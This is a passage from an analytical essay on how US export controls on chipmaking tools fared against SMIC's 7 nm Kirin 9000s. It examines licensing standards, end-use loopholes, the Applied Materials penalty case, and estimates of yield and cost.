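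A government that wants to stop 7 nm production therefore has to block machines that also make older chips, or find out what each machine is for. Blocking them all would cut its own toolmakers off from a large, legitimate market. American officials mostly tried to find out what each machine was for. The exception was the deposition equipment listed under 3B090, which they restricted regardless of its use, but a fab that had been making 14 nm chips for three years probably had many of those tools already.

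Thresholds based on size also lead to disputes about how to measure it. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) gives an example from memory chips. The original limit, an 18 nm half-pitch, covered CXMT's most advanced process. In 2023 BIS changed how it calculated half-pitch, which put the same process just outside the limit, and CXMT renamed the process from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm. A new way of measuring could not exempt SMIC, because the rule covers any fab that makes logic chips whose transistors have fins, as SMIC's do.

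### The "uniquely required" standard

When BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it said it would presume denial for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below. It would decide case by case on items for nodes above 10 nm, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020) reported. The presumption of denial covered only equipment uniquely required at the advanced nodes, so it was not a ban on all equipment that could be used to make 7 nm chips.

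BIS did not define "uniquely required", and its plain meaning is very narrow. Orrick's *The New "Uniquely Required" Standard of U.S. Export Licensing Policy for SMIC* (2021), a law firm's note to exporters, illustrates this with a car that has to travel at 300 miles an hour. An engine that can reach that speed but can also run slower is required for the car, but not uniquely required. To be uniquely required, the engine would have to run at that speed and no other. By the same logic, an etching machine that works at both 14 nm and 7 nm is not uniquely required for 7 nm. According to Orrick, a senior BIS official gave the industry this interpretation on one occasion and roughly the opposite on another.

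Almost nothing except EUV equipment, which BIS named, clearly met the description. American companies don't sell complete EUV machines, so the strict part of the policy barely affected them. For everything else, suppliers could truthfully write in their applications that the machine also made older chips, and the Commerce Department often approved the sale. In a paper for CSIS, Allen blames the wording more than the officials, who are trained to apply a rule as written.

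Between 9 November 2020 and 20 April 2021, BIS approved 188 licences for sales to SMIC, about 90 per cent of the applications it received, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021). The approvals were worth nearly $42 billion. The period starts before the listing because BIS had already told some suppliers that they needed licences.

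The $42 billion total greatly exaggerates what SMIC received. BIS's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) explains that a licence generally lasts four years, that its value is the exporter's estimate of sales over that time, and that exporters leave many licences partly unused. SMIC bought 180 machines from Applied Materials for about $1.4 billion between 2016 and 2020, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026). Applied is the largest American toolmaker, yet the total is thirty times what SMIC spent on those machines. The approval rate is also a little misleading, because exporters tend to apply when they expect to succeed.

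Still, suppliers were getting nine out of ten of the licences they requested for SMIC, which Washington had just listed for its suspected military ties. Industry sources told Allen that BIS began to deny nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced fabs after August 2021, when SMIC had been on the list for eight months. Even after that, some American companies' machines did not need a licence, because the companies built them in places such as Singapore and Malaysia and the machines did not legally count as American.

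### The end-use control from the seller's side

The October 2022 rule replaced the question of what a tool is uniquely required for with the question of what the receiving fab makes. Suppose an American company has an order from China for an etching machine. To decide whether it can ship, the company works through roughly the following steps:

1. It checks whether US export law covers the machine. The law covers anything that leaves the United States. It usually leaves out a machine built abroad if controlled American parts make up no more than 25 per cent of its value, unless a foreign direct product rule applies.
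2. It checks the 3B090 list. An etching machine isn't on it, since the list covers deposition.
3. It checks whether the buyer is on the Entity List. SMIC and its main subsidiaries are, so a sale to them needs a licence in any case, and BIS now judges those applications by the 16/14 nm standard. A sale to an unlisted company may still go ahead without one.
4. It works out which building will receive the machine, and what that building makes.
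5. It asks the buyer for a signed statement of end use and compares this with whatever else it knows.

If the answers indicate that the machine is going to an older production line at an unlisted company, the seller can ship it without asking BIS. If the buyer is SMIC itself, BIS decides, but its officials also rely largely on what the applicant and the customer tell them about where the machine will go.

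The fourth step depends on the meaning of "facility". Later in October 2022 BIS told exporters that a fabrication facility is a building where chips are made at the restricted level. The control therefore also covers an older production line in the same building, as Arnold & Porter's *BIS Publishes FAQs for Export Controls* (2022) explained. But each building on a company's campus counts separately, so ArentFox Schiff told clients in *Just the Facts* that an export might be acceptable unless the customer was in the same building as a controlled fab.

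The rule was clear, and it was strict for SMIC's known advanced fabs. According to CSIS, it effectively prohibited all American shipments to SN1 and SN2. A supplier could no longer get approval by pointing out that its machine would work just as well at 28 nm.

### Where the control can fail

At the first step, which determines whether US law applies, some machines fall outside the law without anybody lying, however well anyone checks the end use. Patel and colleagues describe an etching chamber from the American toolmaker Lam Research that chipmakers need for transistors at the 2 nm generation. Lam can't send it to China from its American factories, but it can legally sell the same chamber from Malaysia to an advanced Chinese fab, even one on the Entity List, provided that no US person helps to make, sell, install or service it. Patel and colleagues also report that Applied Materials and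 KLA, another American toolmaker, do much the same from Singapore.

The rule is also weak because it depends on what the seller knows. A seller usually can't defend a sale by saying it didn't know what a Chinese fab makes, but the buyer's signed statement gives it grounds to believe that the fab makes only older chips. If asking more questions would lose it a large order, the seller has little reason to look for evidence against the statement, unless it fears that BIS will later find some.

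Distributors weaken the check further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance on the rule advised sellers to try to find out from a reseller who the real customer was. If the reseller had no customer yet, the seller could ask it to promise in writing either to report the end use later or to assess the end use and apply for any licence itself. The reseller may be in China, where American officials have little power to check its work. Industry sources told Allen that SMIC had set up a network of shell companies and partner firms to obtain American equipment and parts. If so, SMIC broke US law, but American sellers who honestly believed what the shell companies told them did not.

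The control also depends on what a seller knows at the time of export, but a machine may run for decades. In February 2021 a Chinese news outlet reported that SMIC planned to open a Shanghai factory at 28 nm and later upgrade it to 14 nm. A seller could supply such a factory in good faith, and three years later its machine could be on a restricted production line. In the CSIS paper, Allen wondered how much power the United States would have to punish a company for misusing equipment it already had. The obvious response is to cut off parts and servicing, which works only if nobody else supplies them.

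Finally, the machine may end up in a different place. Patel and colleagues write that a supplier can deliver tools to a warehouse, and the buyer can later move them into any fab. They also found unlisted companies building next to listed ones. Pengjin High-Tech, which they place in Huawei's network, was building its factory across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic chips. Because Pengjin was unlisted, it could import nearly all the equipment that a 7 nm line needs.

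### Two fabs and a bridge

The best-known example from *Fab Whack-A-Mole* is a pair of SMIC fabs joined by a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track that carries wafers between the buildings. Patel and colleagues argue that the two share one continuous cleanroom and are effectively one fab, but they were regulated separately. The restricted building worked on advanced logic chips, while the other officially ran older processes and could import machines for them.

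Under this arrangement, SMIC would not need to smuggle anything. It could install a new etching machine in the second building, as it had told the supplier it would, then send 7 nm wafers across the bridge for an hour and bring them back. An inspector there would find the machine in its declared place.

The example is strong evidence that advanced wafers could move between the two fabs, but weaker evidence that they did. Patel and colleagues don't document any advanced wafer crossing the bridge. They ask whether readers really believe that the two fabs share nothing, which is a fair question but doesn't establish that they share anything. Companies also connect fabs for ordinary reasons, such as sharing spare capacity when a machine breaks down.

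The law did not clearly permit splitting 7 nm production between connected buildings. Under BIS's own definition, a building where part of the production at the restricted level takes place is arguably a restricted facility, so the second building would have come under the control when the first 7 nm wafer arrived for etching, though the supplier would not have known. In December 2024 BIS responded by treating a physical connection to an advanced fab as a warning sign. Sellers must now assume that connected buildings are a single facility unless a BIS advisory opinion resolves the matter, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). BIS still needed this change more than two years after the rule, which suggests that the loophole was real, whether or not SMIC had used it.

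### Machines from Japan and the Netherlands

SMIC did not need to exploit any of these weaknesses while it could buy from Japanese and Dutch suppliers instead. It largely could until Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and the Netherlands' in September, and Dutch deliveries were allowed until 1 January 2024. Companies in both countries also had plenty of warning that these sales would be restricted.

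Chinese imports of chipmaking machines rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same two months of 2023, an increase of 72 per cent, according to a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data that CSIS cites. Most of the imports came from the Netherlands and Japan. Suppliers called such orders "non-market demand" because the buyers placed them for strategic reasons rather than in the expectation of selling more chips.

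The surge is good evidence that Chinese companies were stocking up before the allied controls, but poor evidence about the Kirin 9000s. The figures cover every chip factory in China, and most make older chips. A machine that arrived in June 2023 was also too late to help make chips for phones on sale in August. The summer's imports matter much more for how many chips SMIC could make afterwards.

The customs data also leave out parts and materials, where the gap may have been wider. One industry source told Allen that Japanese firms were "gorging themselves" on sales of complete machines while Korean firms did the same with subsystems and spare parts. Others said Korean companies were training Chinese staff to run fabs and maintain American equipment. Washington had barred US persons from doing this work for advanced fabs, but South Korea had no matching rule. SMIC had received a good deal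 of foreign technical advice before October 2022, and it continued to get advice afterwards from people who were not US persons.

Even after Japan and the Netherlands acted, their controls restricted specific kinds of machine but did not adopt the Entity List or the end-use control, as Patel and colleagues noted in 2024. A fab that Washington regarded as dangerous could still buy anything not on the Dutch or Japanese lists, so it risked little by telling suppliers in those countries what it planned to make. One source told Allen that CXMT was open with its Dutch and Japanese suppliers about its plans to make memory chips beyond the American threshold, while another suspected it of misleading American ones. The allied laws also lacked an equivalent of the US persons rule. When Japan restricted chemical exports to South Korea in 2019, some Japanese suppliers moved production to Korean subsidiaries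 and joint ventures, according to World Bank research that CSIS describes.

American toolmakers had long complained, with some justification, that controls on them alone would simply hand business to these competitors. BIS later found in Applied Materials' records that a manager had warned colleagues in January 2021 that rivals were promising SMIC immediate delivery. But the toolmakers' argument supports a joint policy at least as well as a looser one.

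### Allegations and denials

Allen's industry sources for CSIS disagreed about whether SMIC was diverting American equipment to its 7 nm lines, as Patel and colleagues had alleged. One called diversion of American parts and materials "rampant" even after October 2022, and said SMIC and other advanced Chinese chipmakers were deliberately violating the end-use control. Others said the rumours about complete machines were entirely false, and that third parties, not American companies, were responsible for any diversion of parts.

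The two accounts disagree about whether machines were being diverted, but neither denies that parts were. Parts would also be easier to divert. The maker's engineers usually install an etching machine, adjust it and come back to maintain it, so they have a fair chance of noticing if it has moved to another building or is working on much finer patterns. A valve or a pump arrives in a box, and almost anyone can resell it. The sources who denied that machines were diverted may well have had an interest in doing so, since people in the industry were likely to work for or with the companies under suspicion. But the only support for the accusation against SMIC over its 28 nm purchases has been unnamed sources and a plausible motive.

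SMIC also had a believable innocent explanation, because it has a large and growing number of customers for 28 nm chips. Patel and colleagues accepted that it was expanding its 28 nm lines, but thought the expansion was much smaller than SMIC claimed. A supplier would struggle to distinguish a buyer that planned to use some of its machines for 28 nm and keep the rest in reserve from one that was lying from the start.

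### The Applied Materials case

An enforcement case has since established that American machines reached SMIC illegally, though not in the way Patel and colleagues described. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over sales of ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods, and the second-highest BIS had ever imposed (BIS, 2026).

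Applied had made the implanters' main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them straight to SMIC. In spring 2020 it began planning what it called a dual-build process, in case the government restricted customers such as SMIC. Workers would start each machine in Gloucester, then send it with nearly all the remaining parts to South Korea, where others would finish and test it before shipping it to China. On 25 September 2020 BIS told Applied it needed a licence to send such equipment to SMIC. The next day a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on the Korean plan.

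Applied's trade compliance staff had concluded that the work in Korea "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign goods, which would put them outside the licence requirement. But substantial transformation is a customs law concept that does not appear in the export regulations. The company's computer system blocked shipments to SMIC, and employees overrode the block by hand whenever a machine passed their checklist. Applied sent SMIC the equipment for 54 implanters this way between March 2021 and June 2022, and BIS also charged it with two attempted shipments. The total value was about $126 million.

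Applied admitted the conduct, and BIS accepted that the company had misunderstood the law. TrendForce reports that, according to Applied, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed related investigations without taking action. The misunderstanding may seem doubtful, because Applied built a separate process for one customer and kept shipping everyone else's machines directly from Gloucester. But it was also seeking licences for the same equipment at the time, which is odd behaviour for a company trying to hide its sales.

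The dates matter most for the argument about the Kirin 9000s, because all 54 shipments took place before the end-use control took effect in October 2022. Applied instead broke the licence requirement that came with SMIC's place on the Entity List. SMIC ordered the machines under its own name and deceived no one, and senior managers at both companies supported the plan.

SMIC may have used some of these implanters to make the phone's processor. According to the schedule attached to BIS's charges, eight went to SMSC, SMIC's South China subsidiary, which runs the Shanghai campus where SN1 and SN2 are. They were worth about $19.5 million and arrived between March 2021 and April 2022, early enough to be used for N+2. BIS does not identify the building, so they could equally have gone to the 14 nm line. More than half of the 54 went to a subsidiary in Beijing.

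The case also contains some evidence that restrictions could hurt SMIC. While the licence applications were pending, SMIC urged Applied to ship quickly because a shortage of implanters was holding up the expansion of its Beijing subsidiary. Implanters make up a small part of a fab's budget, but the lack of them was delaying the rest of the fab, as the designers of the controls had hoped. Applied then relieved the shortage by shipping without licences.

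BIS also says that from SMIC's addition to the Entity List in December 2020 through 2023, Applied kept sending SMIC items that it believed were outside US export law, and kept supplying SMIC affiliates that were not on the list. BIS did not charge Applied over these sales. So Patel and colleagues were right that business with SMIC continued after the October 2022 rule, and much of it may have been legal.

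### Which policy the chip tested

SMIC needed several things to make the Kirin 9000s, and different policies covered them. The dates in the table are estimates from the evidence above.

| What SMIC needed | When it probably got it | The policy that this tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for deposition, etching and implanting | Mostly by the middle of 2022 | SMIC's 2020 listing and the licences under it |
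| DUV lithography machines | Before the rule and after it, legally | The American and Dutch decisions not to restrict them earlier |
| Experience with 7 nm production | From about 2020 onwards | No export control directly |
| Parts, materials and servicing in the ten months before the launch | After October 2022, or from stock | The October 2022 rule |
| Permission to make chips for Huawei | Apparently never | The 2020 foreign direct product rule |

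The chip is damaging evidence against the 2020 policy. The government said it wanted to keep SMIC from making chips at 10 nm or below, but then chose a standard that let SMIC buy nearly everything it needed to make them. SMIC was selling 7 nm chips within nineteen months of the listing, and perhaps within seven. The policy failed mainly because of its wording, although Applied's shipments show that suppliers did not always obey even the part that covered them.

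The chip is much weaker evidence against the October 2022 rule. Of the tools that arrived after the rule, only those delivered in the first few months could have helped make chips for the first phones, and nobody has shown that SMIC depended on any of them. The chip does test the idea that a fab would decline without American parts and engineers. SN2 was still running ten months after the rule, and running better than before. This counts only modestly against the rule, because SMIC could have been using stockpiled spare parts, buying Korean ones or getting diverted American ones, and each would imply a different flaw. If SMIC was using up its stockpile, for example, the rule only needed more time.

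The rule was also better designed than the standard it built on. Under the 2020 listing, at least until August 2021, a supplier could tell BIS truthfully that its machine was going to SMIC's most advanced fab and still hope for a licence. Since October 2022, SMIC has needed a false statement, a foreign supplier or a building next door to get such a machine. None of these has been hard to find. The end-use control would therefore deserve most of the criticism it has received even if Huawei had never released the phone. But the evidence for that criticism comes from the machines that SMIC and Huawei's network added in 2023 and 2024, which the rule was supposed to keep from them.

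## How many chips worked and what they cost

SMIC had the tools to make the Kirin 9000s, but a fab with the right tools may still have to throw away most of its chips. The administration's defence relied partly on the belief that this was happening at SMIC. Kendler doubted the chip's yield, and Schleich and Reinsch thought it could be as low as 15 per cent. SMIC has never disclosed the yield of its 7 nm chips, as Asia Times pointed out in February 2024. Every published figure is therefore an outsider's estimate, and most come from unnamed people.

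### The published estimates

The lowest yield estimate circulating in September 2023 was 10 per cent. Patel and colleagues attributed it to "some pundits" and called it nonsense. They did not name the pundits or say how the pundits had arrived at the figure, so it is hard to give it much weight. The figure isn't absurd, though, because companies do sometimes sell chips from a process that ruins most of them. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) cites a reported yield of 10 to 20 per cent for Samsung's first 3 nm process after mass production had begun in 2022.

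Allen's industry sources told CSIS in the autumn of 2023 that SMIC's yield was roughly 50 per cent. He expected it to rise with practice, but thought it might never match what TSMC achieved with EUV. He noted that TSMC had reached 76 per cent at 7 nm in 2017 without EUV. The two figures may not be comparable, because yield depends on the chip's design. Grunewald and Phenicie point out that companies typically quote yield for a standardised test chip. TSMC's figure dates from the year before it began mass production, so it could well be for a test chip rather than a phone processor.

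Other estimates from the period add little. Reuters cited analysts who put the yield below 50 per cent, and chip engineers quoted by Asia Times thought SMIC might reach 50 per cent. DIGITIMES inferred in September 2023 that the yield must be satisfactory, since SMIC was supplying Huawei with phone chips. The deliveries show only that Huawei, which could not get the chips made elsewhere, found the yield acceptable.

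Patel and colleagues gave a much more favourable figure, as a defect density rather than a percentage. Their contacts in China told them that the yield was good and that D0, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre of wafer, was about 0.14. TSMC's 5 and 6 nm processes had about half that defect density. Patel and colleagues called their contacts' claims hearsay and looked for physical evidence to support them.

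In February 2024 the Financial Times published a much gloomier account. According to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*, three people connected to Chinese chip designers said that SMIC charged 40 to 50 per cent more for its 5 and 7 nm products than TSMC did for similar ones. The newspaper also reported that SMIC's 7 nm yield was less than a third of TSMC's, which Asia Times attributes to unnamed experts. Foundry customers should know the prices well, but they are likely to know yields mainly from their own chips, which may be much larger than a phone processor and so harder to make without a defect.

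### Chips that fail and chips that are too slow

Part of the disagreement may come from two meanings of "work". A chip can fail outright because a wire is broken or two wires touch, and the share of chips without such faults is the defect yield. A chip can also function but run too slowly or use too much power to meet its specification, and the share that meets it is the parametric yield. Patel told ChinaTalk that most yield losses in the industry are parametric.

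D0 measures only defects. As the calculation below shows, a D0 of 0.14 means that about 86 per cent of Kirin 9000s chips would be free of fatal defects. If four in ten of those failed the tests for speed or power, the overall yield would be about 50 per cent, the figure Allen's sources gave. The two best-known estimates from 2023 could therefore both be right. Patel and colleagues acknowledged that parametric yield, the share of defect-free chips that pass those tests, was the more important figure and that they did not know it.

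They did have two kinds of indirect evidence. The first was the teardown photographs, in which the transistor fins and the lowest wires looked straight and even. In a poor process they tend to be wavy, which raises their resistance and slows the transistors. The photographs are therefore reasonable evidence about parametric yield, but almost none about defects. A D0 of 0.14 means one fatal defect in every 7 cm² of wafer, and even if nine chips in ten failed, there would be only about one in every 0.5 cm². A microscope image covering a micrometre or so of a chip would almost certainly miss it, and the chip in the photographs had already passed its tests.

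The second kind of evidence was how little performance varied between Mate 60 Pro phones. Manufacturers sort finished chips by performance, a practice called binning, and sell only those that meet a minimum. If too few pass, they can lower the minimum, but the phones then vary more, as they did with the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1. Benchmarks that Mate 60 Pro owners posted on Chinese forums varied very little, so Patel and colleagues concluded that Huawei had not needed to lower its minimum.

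The inference is plausible but not secure. A manufacturer can also get very uniform phones by setting a strict minimum and throwing away every chip below it, which makes its yield terrible. Huawei badly needed chips, so it had good reason not to do this. But it could have chosen a modest clock speed that nearly every working chip could reach, which would give uniform phones and a high parametric yield at lower performance. Patel and colleagues had seen no rigorous test of many phones under the same conditions, and Patel described all this evidence as "soft". It makes a yield of 10 per cent look unlikely, but can't distinguish between 50 and 86 per cent.

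### From yield to cost

If defects land at random on a wafer, the defect yield follows from a short formula:

yield = exp(−area × D0)

The area times D0 is the average number of fatal defects per chip, and the exponential gives the chance that a chip has none. The Kirin 9000s measures 107 mm², or 1.07 cm², so with a D0 of 0.14 the average chip has 0.15 fatal defects, and 86 per cent of chips have none. If defects were the only cause of failure, a yield of 50 per cent would imply a D0 of about 0.65, and a yield of 10 per cent would imply about 2.15, fifteen times the figure Patel and colleagues had heard.

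The Financial Times claim that SMIC's yield was a third of TSMC's implies a different defect density (D0) at SMIC depending on the size of the chip. If TSMC's D0 was about 0.07, half the figure that Patel and colleagues heard for SMIC, its yield on a chip of this size would be 93 per cent. A third of that is 31 per cent, which implies a D0 of about 1.1 at SMIC. But if the newspaper's sources had an AI chip of 8 cm² in mind, TSMC's yield would be 57 per cent and a third of it 19 per cent, which implies a D0 of only 0.21 at SMIC. Nobody reported the chip size, so the claim could be far from Patel and colleagues' figure or fairly close to it.

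The cost of a working chip depends on the yield, the number of chips on a wafer and the price of the wafer. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm², enough for 660 chips of this size if no area were wasted. About 60 would extend past the round edge, which leaves about 600, though CSIS uses 550. CSIS assumes a wafer price of $10,000, about what Apple paid TSMC for a 7 nm wafer. The table uses 600 chips and $10,000 per wafer.

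| Yield | Basis | Implied D0 | Working chips per wafer | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | D0 reported to Patel and colleagues | 0.14 | 516 | $19 |
| 50% | Industry sources of CSIS | 0.65 | 300 | $33 |
| 31% | Upper limit from the Financial Times report, for a phone chip | 1.1 | 186 | $54 |
| 10% | Unnamed pundits | 2.15 | 60 | $167 |

These costs leave out design, testing and packaging. They also assume that SMIC's wafers cost the same as TSMC's, which is doubtful. If the reported premium of 40 to 50 per cent applies to wafers, a working chip costs $47 to $50 at a yield of 50 per cent and about $75 to $80 at 31 per cent.

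If the premium instead applies to finished chips, it would not cover SMIC's costs at the yield the Financial Times reported. If SMIC spent as much on a wafer as TSMC but got a third as many working chips, each one would cost it three times as much, and a price 50 per cent above TSMC's would cover only half of that. Either the yield was better than the report suggested, or SMIC or its funders were already subsidising the chips heavily.

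These costs were too small to keep the chip out of an expensive phone. CSIS cites estimates by Fomalhaut Techno Solutions, a Tokyo research company, that Apple paid TSMC $46 for each of its 5 nm processors and $110 for each 4 nm one. On the 50 per cent estimate, even with the premium, Huawei was paying about as much per chip as Apple had for its 5 nm processor. Huawei's chip was older and slower, but the extra cost was a few tens of dollars on a phone that costs many hundreds.

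Yole Group, a French market research firm, sells a more precise cost estimate that isn't public. *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s SoC in HUAWEI Mate 60 Pro* works out what the chip cost to make from its physical structure, and covers the wafer, the die, the packaging and a likely selling price. Its table of contents lists the yields, the most important figures, under "hypotheses", so Yole had to assume them too.

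Huawei's sales plans are a better check on the 10 per cent figure. The company expected to sell about 40 million phones in 2023, roughly half of them with the new chip, according to CSIS. Making 20 million processors would require about 330,000 wafers at a 10 per cent yield, or about 67,000 at 50 per cent. One of Allen's sources said that SMIC was devoting about a third of a capacity of 35,000 wafers a month to 7 nm chips. At that rate, making the 20 million processors would take more than two years at a 10 per cent yield, but less than six months at 50 per cent. Huawei's figures were for planned sales, but it could hardly have planned to sell that many phones if the yield were only 10 per cent.

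### Why large AI chips suffer more

The AI chips that Washington feared SMIC would make can be much larger than a phone processor. The largest die that a lithography machine can print is about 8.5 cm². A wafer has room for about 65 chips of 8 cm². If D0 is 0.14, the formula gives a yield of 33 per cent, so 21 of them would work and each would cost about $470. If D0 is 0.65, the yield is only 0.6 per cent, and SMIC would have to process nearly three wafers to get one working chip, at a cost of about $28,000.

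The two estimates differ by only $14 for a phone chip, but for a large AI chip they differ enough to determine whether the business is viable. This is also why a new process usually starts with phone chips. According to CSIS, makers of AI chips tend to adopt a process about two years after phone makers, when the defect rate has fallen.

The formula is too pessimistic about large chips, because real defects cluster. A scratch or a burst of particles may put five defects on one chip and leave its neighbours clean, which wastes fewer chips than five defects on five chips. A common refinement allows for this:

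yield = (1 + area × D0 / α)^−α

The parameter α describes how evenly the defects are spread, with a small value meaning strong clustering. With α set at 2, if the phone chip's yield is 50 per cent, the 8 cm² chip's yield is about 6 per cent, which is ten times the simple formula's result but still very poor. With a D0 of 0.14, the large chip's yield rises from 33 per cent under the simple formula to 41 per cent.

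Designers can also salvage some damaged chips. An AI chip contains many copies of the same circuit, so its maker can switch off a faulty copy and sell the chip as a slightly slower model. Phone makers can do this too, though a fault in a part that has no duplicate still ruins the chip. A published yield may include these partly working chips, but reports rarely say whether it does.

### Later estimates

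By 2025 most published estimates were for AI chips, especially Huawei's Ascend series. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip that year, joins two dies of about 665 mm² each, according to the research group Epoch AI. SMIC was making it on N+2, the same process it used for the Kirin 9000s. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC's yield on the 910C had risen to nearly 40 per cent and that the production line had made a profit for the first time. *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, by Tsai and Li, describes that report and adds that Huawei was aiming for 60 per cent.

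Banks' estimates were a little lower. Mizuho, a Japanese bank, estimated a yield of about 30 per cent for Ascend chips in 2025 and, according to Wccftech, called it "fairly low". Morgan Stanley expected 30 per cent by the end of that year, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, which relied on a snippet of the bank's report that someone had posted on social media. Only about one in five of the chips SMIC made for Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, met their targets, according to Tom's Hardware. Cambricon might be able to sell some of the others as lesser products.

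These yields are lower than the 50 per cent of 2023, but they are for chips six times as large. On a die of 665 mm², a yield of 40 per cent implies a D0 of about 0.14, and 30 per cent implies 0.18. At those defect densities, a phone processor the size of the Kirin 9000s would have a defect yield of 82 to 86 per cent. Huawei's target of 60 per cent for the larger die implies a D0 of just under 0.08, about what Patel and colleagues reported for TSMC.

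This conversion is rough. If the Ascend figures include chips with some parts switched off, the true defect density is higher. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) also reported in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million AI dies from TSMC in breach of export controls, and a yield figure that mixed the two suppliers' dies would overstate SMIC's yield. Still, the estimates for 2025 come from several sources, and all are consistent with a process that by then made phone chips fairly well.

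There is little evidence on the yields of phone chips themselves. In a 2026 example of how chip size affects yield, Epoch AI assumed that 70 per cent of Kirin 9020s worked. The Kirin 9020 is a later N+2 processor with an area of 137 mm². At the same defect density, an 800 mm² chip would have a yield of only 12 per cent, and each wafer would produce about thirty times as many working phone chips as large AI chips. The Kirin 9000s, which is smaller than the 9020, would have a yield of about 76 per cent. This figure is illustrative, but it falls between the 50 per cent figure for 2023 and the 82 to 86 per cent implied by the Ascend reports. Most likely, about half the chips worked when the Mate 60 Pro came out, and three-quarters or more did two years later.

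SemiAnalysis became less enthusiastic over the same period. In 2023 it titled a section of its report "Good Yields". In September 2025 Patel and colleagues called the yields of SMIC's 7 nm processes "poor", and blamed immaturity, export controls and the difficulty of making dies as large as the Ascend's. The size of the dies accounts for much of the change. But the process was still immature after two years of commercial phone-chip production, so its yields in 2023 were probably not as good as the firm had believed.

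Huawei's designs also suggest that yield remained a problem. Its main AI chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of about 400 mm², where the 910C used two of about 665 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to improve yield, because it expected to rely more on SMIC and less on TSMC. At the defect density in Epoch's phone example, the smaller die would raise the yield from about 18 to 35 per cent. A summary of TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also suggests that smaller dies, joined by advanced packaging, would let Chinese companies reach reasonable yields. Designers normally want as much silicon in an AI chip as they can get, so Huawei would have had little reason to cut the area by 40 per cent if large dies had been cheap to make.

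### The price of avoiding EUV

Cost depends on more than yield, because multipatterning makes each wafer more expensive to process. Patel and colleagues estimated that, for a future 5 nm process at SMIC, lithography would cost 55 to 60 per cent more without EUV. Lithography makes up only about 30 per cent of the cost of processing a 5 nm wafer, so the whole wafer would cost 16.5 to 18 per cent more to process, which they rounded to about 20 per cent.

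Chip engineers gave a far higher estimate, telling Asia Times that 5 nm chips made with DUV could cost several times as much as those made with EUV. The two estimates are compatible, because Patel and colleagues were pricing a wafer and the engineers were pricing a chip. The engineers expected SMIC's yield at 5 nm to be 30 to 40 per cent, while TSMC had reportedly reached 80 per cent in 2019. With those yields and a wafer that costs 18 per cent more, each working chip would cost between 2.4 and 3.1 times as much, mostly because of the lower yield. Burn Lin, a former vice-president of TSMC, also warned that multipatterning at 5 nm could result in a low yield.

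Lacking EUV should be less of a disadvantage at 7 nm, and it is no disadvantage compared with TSMC's first 7 nm process, which didn't use EUV either. The $10,000 in CSIS's calculation is roughly what Apple paid for wafers from TSMC's 7 nm generation. If SMIC's 7 nm wafers cost more than TSMC's, the likelier causes are that SMIC spreads the price of its machines over fewer wafers and has trouble getting tools and parts. EUV would still have helped, but TSMC had shown that a foundry could make good money at 7 nm without it.

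Yield may also depend on which DUV machine SMIC used. Some analysts believed that it had used ASML's NXT:2000i for the Kirin 9000s. Asia Times reported that China had fewer than five machines that advanced, and expected a lower yield from the older NXT:1980Di. The Dutch controls of September 2023 covered the NXT:2000i but not the NXT:1980Di, so they could raise SMIC's costs without stopping production. The effect was probably modest. O'Laughlin told ChinaTalk that the two models differ mainly in the equipment that aligns the chip's layers. Patel and colleagues point out that TSMC reached very high yields at 7 nm with an even older version of the 1980 series.

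### What high cost proves when a state will pay

CSIS calculated that a Chinese subsidy of $4.2 billion a year would cover Huawei's entire bill for 7 nm wafers, so the chips would not need to make commercial sense. The estimate assumes that SMIC produces 35,000 wafers a month and Huawei buys all of them at $10,000 each.

This is far more than Huawei would need, since it would then get its processors free and could still sell the phones. A more realistic subsidy would cover only the chips that fail. At the costs in the table, processors for the 60 million phones that analysts expected Huawei to sell in 2024 would cost about $2 billion at a 50 per cent yield and $1.2 billion at an 86 per cent yield. The difference of about $800 million a year is small compared with the roughly $47 billion in the third phase of the Big Fund. If SMIC's wafers cost 50 per cent more than in the table, the difference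 grows to about $1.2 billion.

The government can also help without spending anything. Allen noted in his CSIS paper that Beijing had told state employees not to use Apple phones, and thought pressure to buy Huawei's might follow. In a protected market, customers make up for the low yield by paying higher prices or accepting slower phones. Commentators in Asia Times considered SMIC's plan to make 5 nm chips for Huawei more a political project than a commercial one. Douglas Fuller, an expert on China's chip industry, wondered whether the two companies simply wanted to show the government that it was possible. "If money is no object, then it might happen," he told the Financial Times, as quoted by Tom's Hardware.

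Schleich and Reinsch had expected production of the Kirin 9000s to be unprofitable and unsustainable. It may have been unprofitable, at least at first, but production at a loss can continue for as long as its backers are able and willing to fund it. Huawei went on to sell two more generations of phone processors made on N+2. High cost is better evidence for the weaker claim that something was making SMIC less efficient than TSMC. The October 2022 rule may have contributed by cutting off American engineers and parts. But every foundry starts a new process with a low yield, and SMIC had already lost access to EUV before the rule. Nobody has published a way to separate these causes.

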